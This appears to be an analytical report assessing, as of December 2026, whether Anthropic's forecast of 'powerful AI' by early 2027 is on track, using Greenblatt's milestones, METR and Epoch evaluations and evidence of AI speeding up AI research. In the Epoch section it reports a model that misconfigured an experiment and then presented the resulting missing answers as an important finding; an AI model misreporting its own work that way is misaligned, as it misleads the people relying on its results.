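In February 2026, when Patel raised METR's first trial, Amodei replied that within Anthropic the gain was "really unambiguous". He said the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself about whether its tools worked. That isn't a strong argument, because the developers in the trial were professionals too and misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points. But he then gave a modest estimate, that coding models were speeding up the company's overall progress by perhaps 15 to 20 percent, compared with about 5 percent six months earlier.

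This estimate and the staff poll's fourfold gain differ less than they appear to, because the poll asked about people's own output and Amodei was talking about the whole company's progress. If AI makes a quarter of a company's work four times faster and the rest no faster, the whole gets done only about 23 percent faster. The October 2025 claims are harder to reconcile with his estimate. Amodei now says the overall gain was 5 percent around that time, but he was then telling Benioff that teams were roughly ten times as productive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

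### Did Amodei admit the miss?

Greenblatt objected more to what Amodei said afterwards than to the missed deadline. Amodei had called the forecast "absolutely true" when it was probably false, then qualified the claim without clearly withdrawing it. Greenblatt didn't blame the journalists who repeated the claim. He concluded that people shouldn't trust Amodei's offhand remarks much, even on a simple question about his own company, unless something more official backs them up.

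Greenblatt also thought that Amodei had incentives to mislead, both to appear to have been right and to make AI progress seem fast. These incentives matter more at Anthropic than at most companies, because part of its plan for reducing the risks of AI depends on the public and governments believing what it says about them. He worried that Anthropic would handle the forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 in the same way and admit a mistake late, if at all.

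In the February interview with Patel, Amodei replied that people had repeatedly misunderstood him. They thought he had predicted that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers, but he said he had meant only that AI would write 90 percent of the lines of code. He now called that "a very weak criterion" and listed much harder ones. The first was AI writing all the lines, which he thought would make a big difference to productivity. The next was AI doing 90 percent of everything an engineer does, including testing features, setting up computer systems and writing memos, followed by AI doing all of it. Even then, he said, engineers might find new work managing the AI. He expected demand for engineers to fall by 90 percent, but later still.

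This distinction is sensible, and Amodei had already drawn it in March 2025, when he said people would still have to decide what the software was for and how to design it. But it doesn't answer Greenblatt, whose complaint was about the number and not about jobs. Amodei repeated that 90 percent had "happened at Anthropic", a few weeks after the company's spokesperson had said 70 to 90 percent. He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier. It was actually eleven, which made the deadline look more recent than it was. It seems more likely that he was careless than that he was lying, but the mistakes all favoured him.

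Anthropic's June 2026 article did part of what Greenblatt had asked by giving an official figure and a clear account of what it included. In a footnote, Anthropic explains the gap between the measured share and the leaders' estimates but doesn't mention that a deadline had passed. In the exchange with Benioff, Amodei had qualified his claim by team, and the explanation about scripts came later.

Greenblatt gave Amodei credit for making the forecast. Few heads of AI companies make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong within six months, and Greenblatt worried that criticising this one would discourage them from doing so. He wanted more predictions that covered the next 3 to 12 months, had clear tests, and concerned things that matter more than lines of code, such as which engineering tasks AI could do alone.

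At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. That range ends in January 2027. A month later he gave Patel an estimate of one or two years. He has not said how to measure this, and in August the agents at Anthropic still spent most of their time waiting for people.

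## Is "powerful AI" on course to arrive by early 2027?

Based on public evidence, powerful AI does not exist as of December 2026, and it probably won't by the spring. Even so, AI is well ahead of what many sceptics expected a year ago, and it seems to be speeding up the development of its successors at Anthropic. Judging whether the forecast is on course requires intermediate milestones. Anthropic did not publish any, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked some out in November 2025.

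### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt asked what work AI could take over if it matched Amodei's description of powerful AI. He listed three kinds:

- **AI research and development (AI R&D).** AI could do virtually all of it, and progress would be at least about as fast as it is with people.
- **Scientific R&D.** In most fields, AI could do nearly everything that the staff of any one company or laboratory can do remotely.
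- **White-collar jobs.** AI could do the vast majority of those that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States.

He would call the forecast wrong if AI plainly could not do these things by the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous, since he would normally take "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year. He treated AI R&D as the minimum, because AI companies will try hard to automate it first and their staff will know whether they have succeeded. The system would not have to be on sale, though he expected strong public evidence soon after it existed.

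Greenblatt thought powerful AI by early 2027 was about 6 percent likely. His main reason was the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete. If the trend continued, by the end of 2026 models would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. He expected them to do worse on a company's real engineering work than on METR's tasks, which are easy to check.

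Some people thought AI would greatly accelerate AI R&D long before it could do all the work itself. Greenblatt replied that engineering is only one part of AI R&D, so even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70 percent. Others thought the time-horizon trend would steepen, but it would have to do so within about two doublings, and a steady exponential fitted the past data better. A breakthrough in algorithms could also push progress above the trend, but Greenblatt thought breakthroughs that large happened roughly once a decade.

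He had more sympathy for a cruder argument. In eighteen months, AI had gone from hardly being able to do software engineering by itself to doing it decently, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate it fully. This made him less confident in the trend, and he gave a 15 percent chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times faster by the end of 2026. But even if AI had fully automated engineering by then, he thought powerful AI would still be less likely than not to arrive by early 2027. The few remaining skills might be hard to train, and it might take one to four years to get from AI that can do all engineering to AI that can do almost anything.

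### The milestones for a March 2027 arrival

Greenblatt adapted the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 had reached the level the scenario gave for June 2025, 27 months before powerful AI. For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, 17 months away, each stage would have to take about 60 percent as long as in the scenario.

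His figures for engineers' speed cover the whole job, including meetings and design. "Three times as fast" means AI is as useful to the company as having every engineer do everything three times as fast. The number of lines of code can rise much more than that.

| Date | What a March 2027 arrival required | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes one-day tasks | Roughly met that spring |
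| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; two-week tasks | Speed disputed; METR's tasks too short to test the rest |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; tasks of many months | Speed possibly met at Anthropic; task length met only on some easily checked software |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Not shown |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI R&D | Not yet due |

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three or four times slower than this. He thought that by December 2026 engineers would be about 1.75 times as fast and AI would typically complete tasks that take nearly a day, which would put the March milestone about nine months late.

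### Did AI keep to the schedule?

AI progress kept to the schedule at first. In spring 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic. Greenblatt had guessed that horizons on real company tasks were about half as long as on METR's tasks, which gives at least eight hours, or one working day. AI had therefore reached the March milestone more or less on time, and was already at the level METR's trend predicted for the end of the year.

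The June milestone is harder to check. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, or 160 hours on METR's scale by the same conversion. METR said Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks, so METR could not have detected a horizon ten times as long. The conversion factor was also a guess based on 2025 models.

Results at higher reliability were less dramatic. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, written that spring, Greenblatt put the best public models at a little over an hour at 80 percent reliability and guessed that the best unreleased ones were at just under two hours. These figures were roughly in line with the old trend. He added that the measure increasingly depended on niche tasks that have little to do with automating AI research.

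Anthropic's own projection in June 2026 was also slower than the schedule. The company wrote that AI could become able to do tasks that take a skilled person days in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. Greenblatt had estimated that AI would need to be completing two-week tasks by June 2026 for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027.

Progress was much faster on software tasks whose results a computer can easily check. His schedule had AI rewriting an entire compiler from scratch in October or November 2026. By April, he reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI could often do jobs of about that kind. He now expected time horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026 on such tasks if they did not need many new ideas. He also raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent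 to just under 30 percent, which is about half of Clark's estimate for a similar milestone.

The same month, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt examined the claim that Mythos Preview had quadrupled staff productivity. He took it to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff did four hours' work every hour. He thought a gain that large very unlikely, but said his timeline would be radically shorter if he believed in it. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

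Greenblatt had said in advance that if engineers were three times as fast by June and AI was usually completing multi-week tasks, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15 percent. So even if AI had met the June milestone in full, he would still have expected the forecast to fail.

### Is AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner?

In mathematics, powerful AI is on course to arrive by early 2027. Amodei wrote in his essay that powerful AI must be able to prove unsolved theorems, and an OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative. The newsletter Latent Space reported that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already scored 97.6 percent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test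 of very difficult mathematics. However, other people posed these problems, whereas a scientist who wins a Nobel Prize has often found a question that others missed or ignored.

The case for Nobel-level work in the natural sciences is much weaker. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the newest models on 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, including biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering, so a high overall score does not show that a model is good at biology. Doing professional tasks well is also a much lower standard than making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Biological discoveries usually need experiments, so they take longer to confirm than proofs and give developers less to train on.

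AI models are also weaker at writing and argument than at mathematics. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. However, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thought a video that Claude Fable 5.2 made from a single request was about as good as a human expert's. He called the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still found important areas where it was well behind people. Amodei's standard for "powerful AI" is also higher than Mollick's for AGI.

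### Can it work alone for days?

AI models can complete some software projects, but they handle ordinary office work much less reliably. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

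Some of the mistakes were failures of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to copy but still produced a chart with far too much information. But it had become good enough at making simpler charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

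The overall result was the same with newer models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

Anthropic's internal figures look better. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it in Claude Code, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, Claude took about two hours to find out why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would have taken a person two or three days. Another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, so these figures deserve less trust than Epoch's. The work also differs, because an automatic test can show whether a crashed job runs again but not whether a research plan is sensible.

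Amodei's definition also requires AI to use a computer better than the most capable people do. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. The improvement is quick, but the score alone does not show that AI has overtaken the best human users.

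### How much of AI research can AI do?

AI is already better than people at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These speed-ups would not carry over to full-sized training runs, but they allow a fair comparison between models and people on the same task.

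In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, the question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between poor and perfect supervision in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

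Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.5. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong move, the same Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

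Following Mythos Preview would beat following the researcher more than half the time only if researchers went astray in over two-thirds of their decisions. This assumes that every case had a clear winner and that Mythos Preview's own score in the second set was also about 20 percent. Anthropic said "large performance gaps" remained in choosing goals for both engineering and research.

Those gaps had not closed by November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated tests, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. Designing evaluations is routine AI research, so this result is hard to reconcile with AI being about to do virtually all of the work.

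### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Even without good judgement, AI could make research much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that it has. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and examining private data. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

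These figures are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where AI was already strongest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

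If METR is right, though, Greenblatt's schedule looks less far-fetched. If AI accounted for four-fifths of the extra speed, it alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had estimated that engineers would have to work ten times faster to achieve that, and ten times is double his September milestone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

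Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reached a similar figure by a different argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settled on about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

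Anthropic's official estimates have been lower, but they have risen. In August, the company told the public that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this claim was less certain in the private version of the document, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. In late September, the system card (a technical report released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz.

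The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. By early November the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Meeting it would still fall far short of the virtually full automation that Greenblatt's test requires.

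#### OpenAI's faster pretraining

Anthropic's prediction would come true if any company built powerful AI, so OpenAI's progress counts too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published data on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

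AI-driven research may have caused the jump, but gw argues for a more ordinary explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once. This fits the timing of the jump, and it would mean that the fast rate is temporary.

The effect on what models can do is also unclear. Two broad indices of AI ability show no comparable break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not include what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. A sudden fall in loss is therefore weak evidence that powerful AI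 is months away.

### Which parts of the forecast are met?

| Requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobel-level mathematics | Met |
| Nobel-level physics, biology and writing | Not shown |
| Using a computer better than the best people | Partly met |
| Working alone for days or weeks | Partly met: some large software projects, but not Epoch's office work |
| Copies that collaborate | Met on a small scale; millions of fast copies not shown |
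| Virtually full automation of AI R&D | Unmet |
| Virtually full automation of remote science and office work | Unmet |

To pass Greenblatt's test, AI would have to go from designing no useful evaluations to running whole research programmes in about seven months. The acceleration at Anthropic makes that less absurd than it would have been a year ago, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop it. A company could also have an unreleased model that is better than any model in the public tests.

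But even most people who expect the acceleration to continue give later dates. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of automated AI research by March 2028. In September 2026, Latent Space reported that Pachocki considered GPT-6 Astra the automated research "intern" he had wanted. Greenblatt's 6 percent now looks somewhat low, but powerful AI by July 2027 is still much less likely than not.
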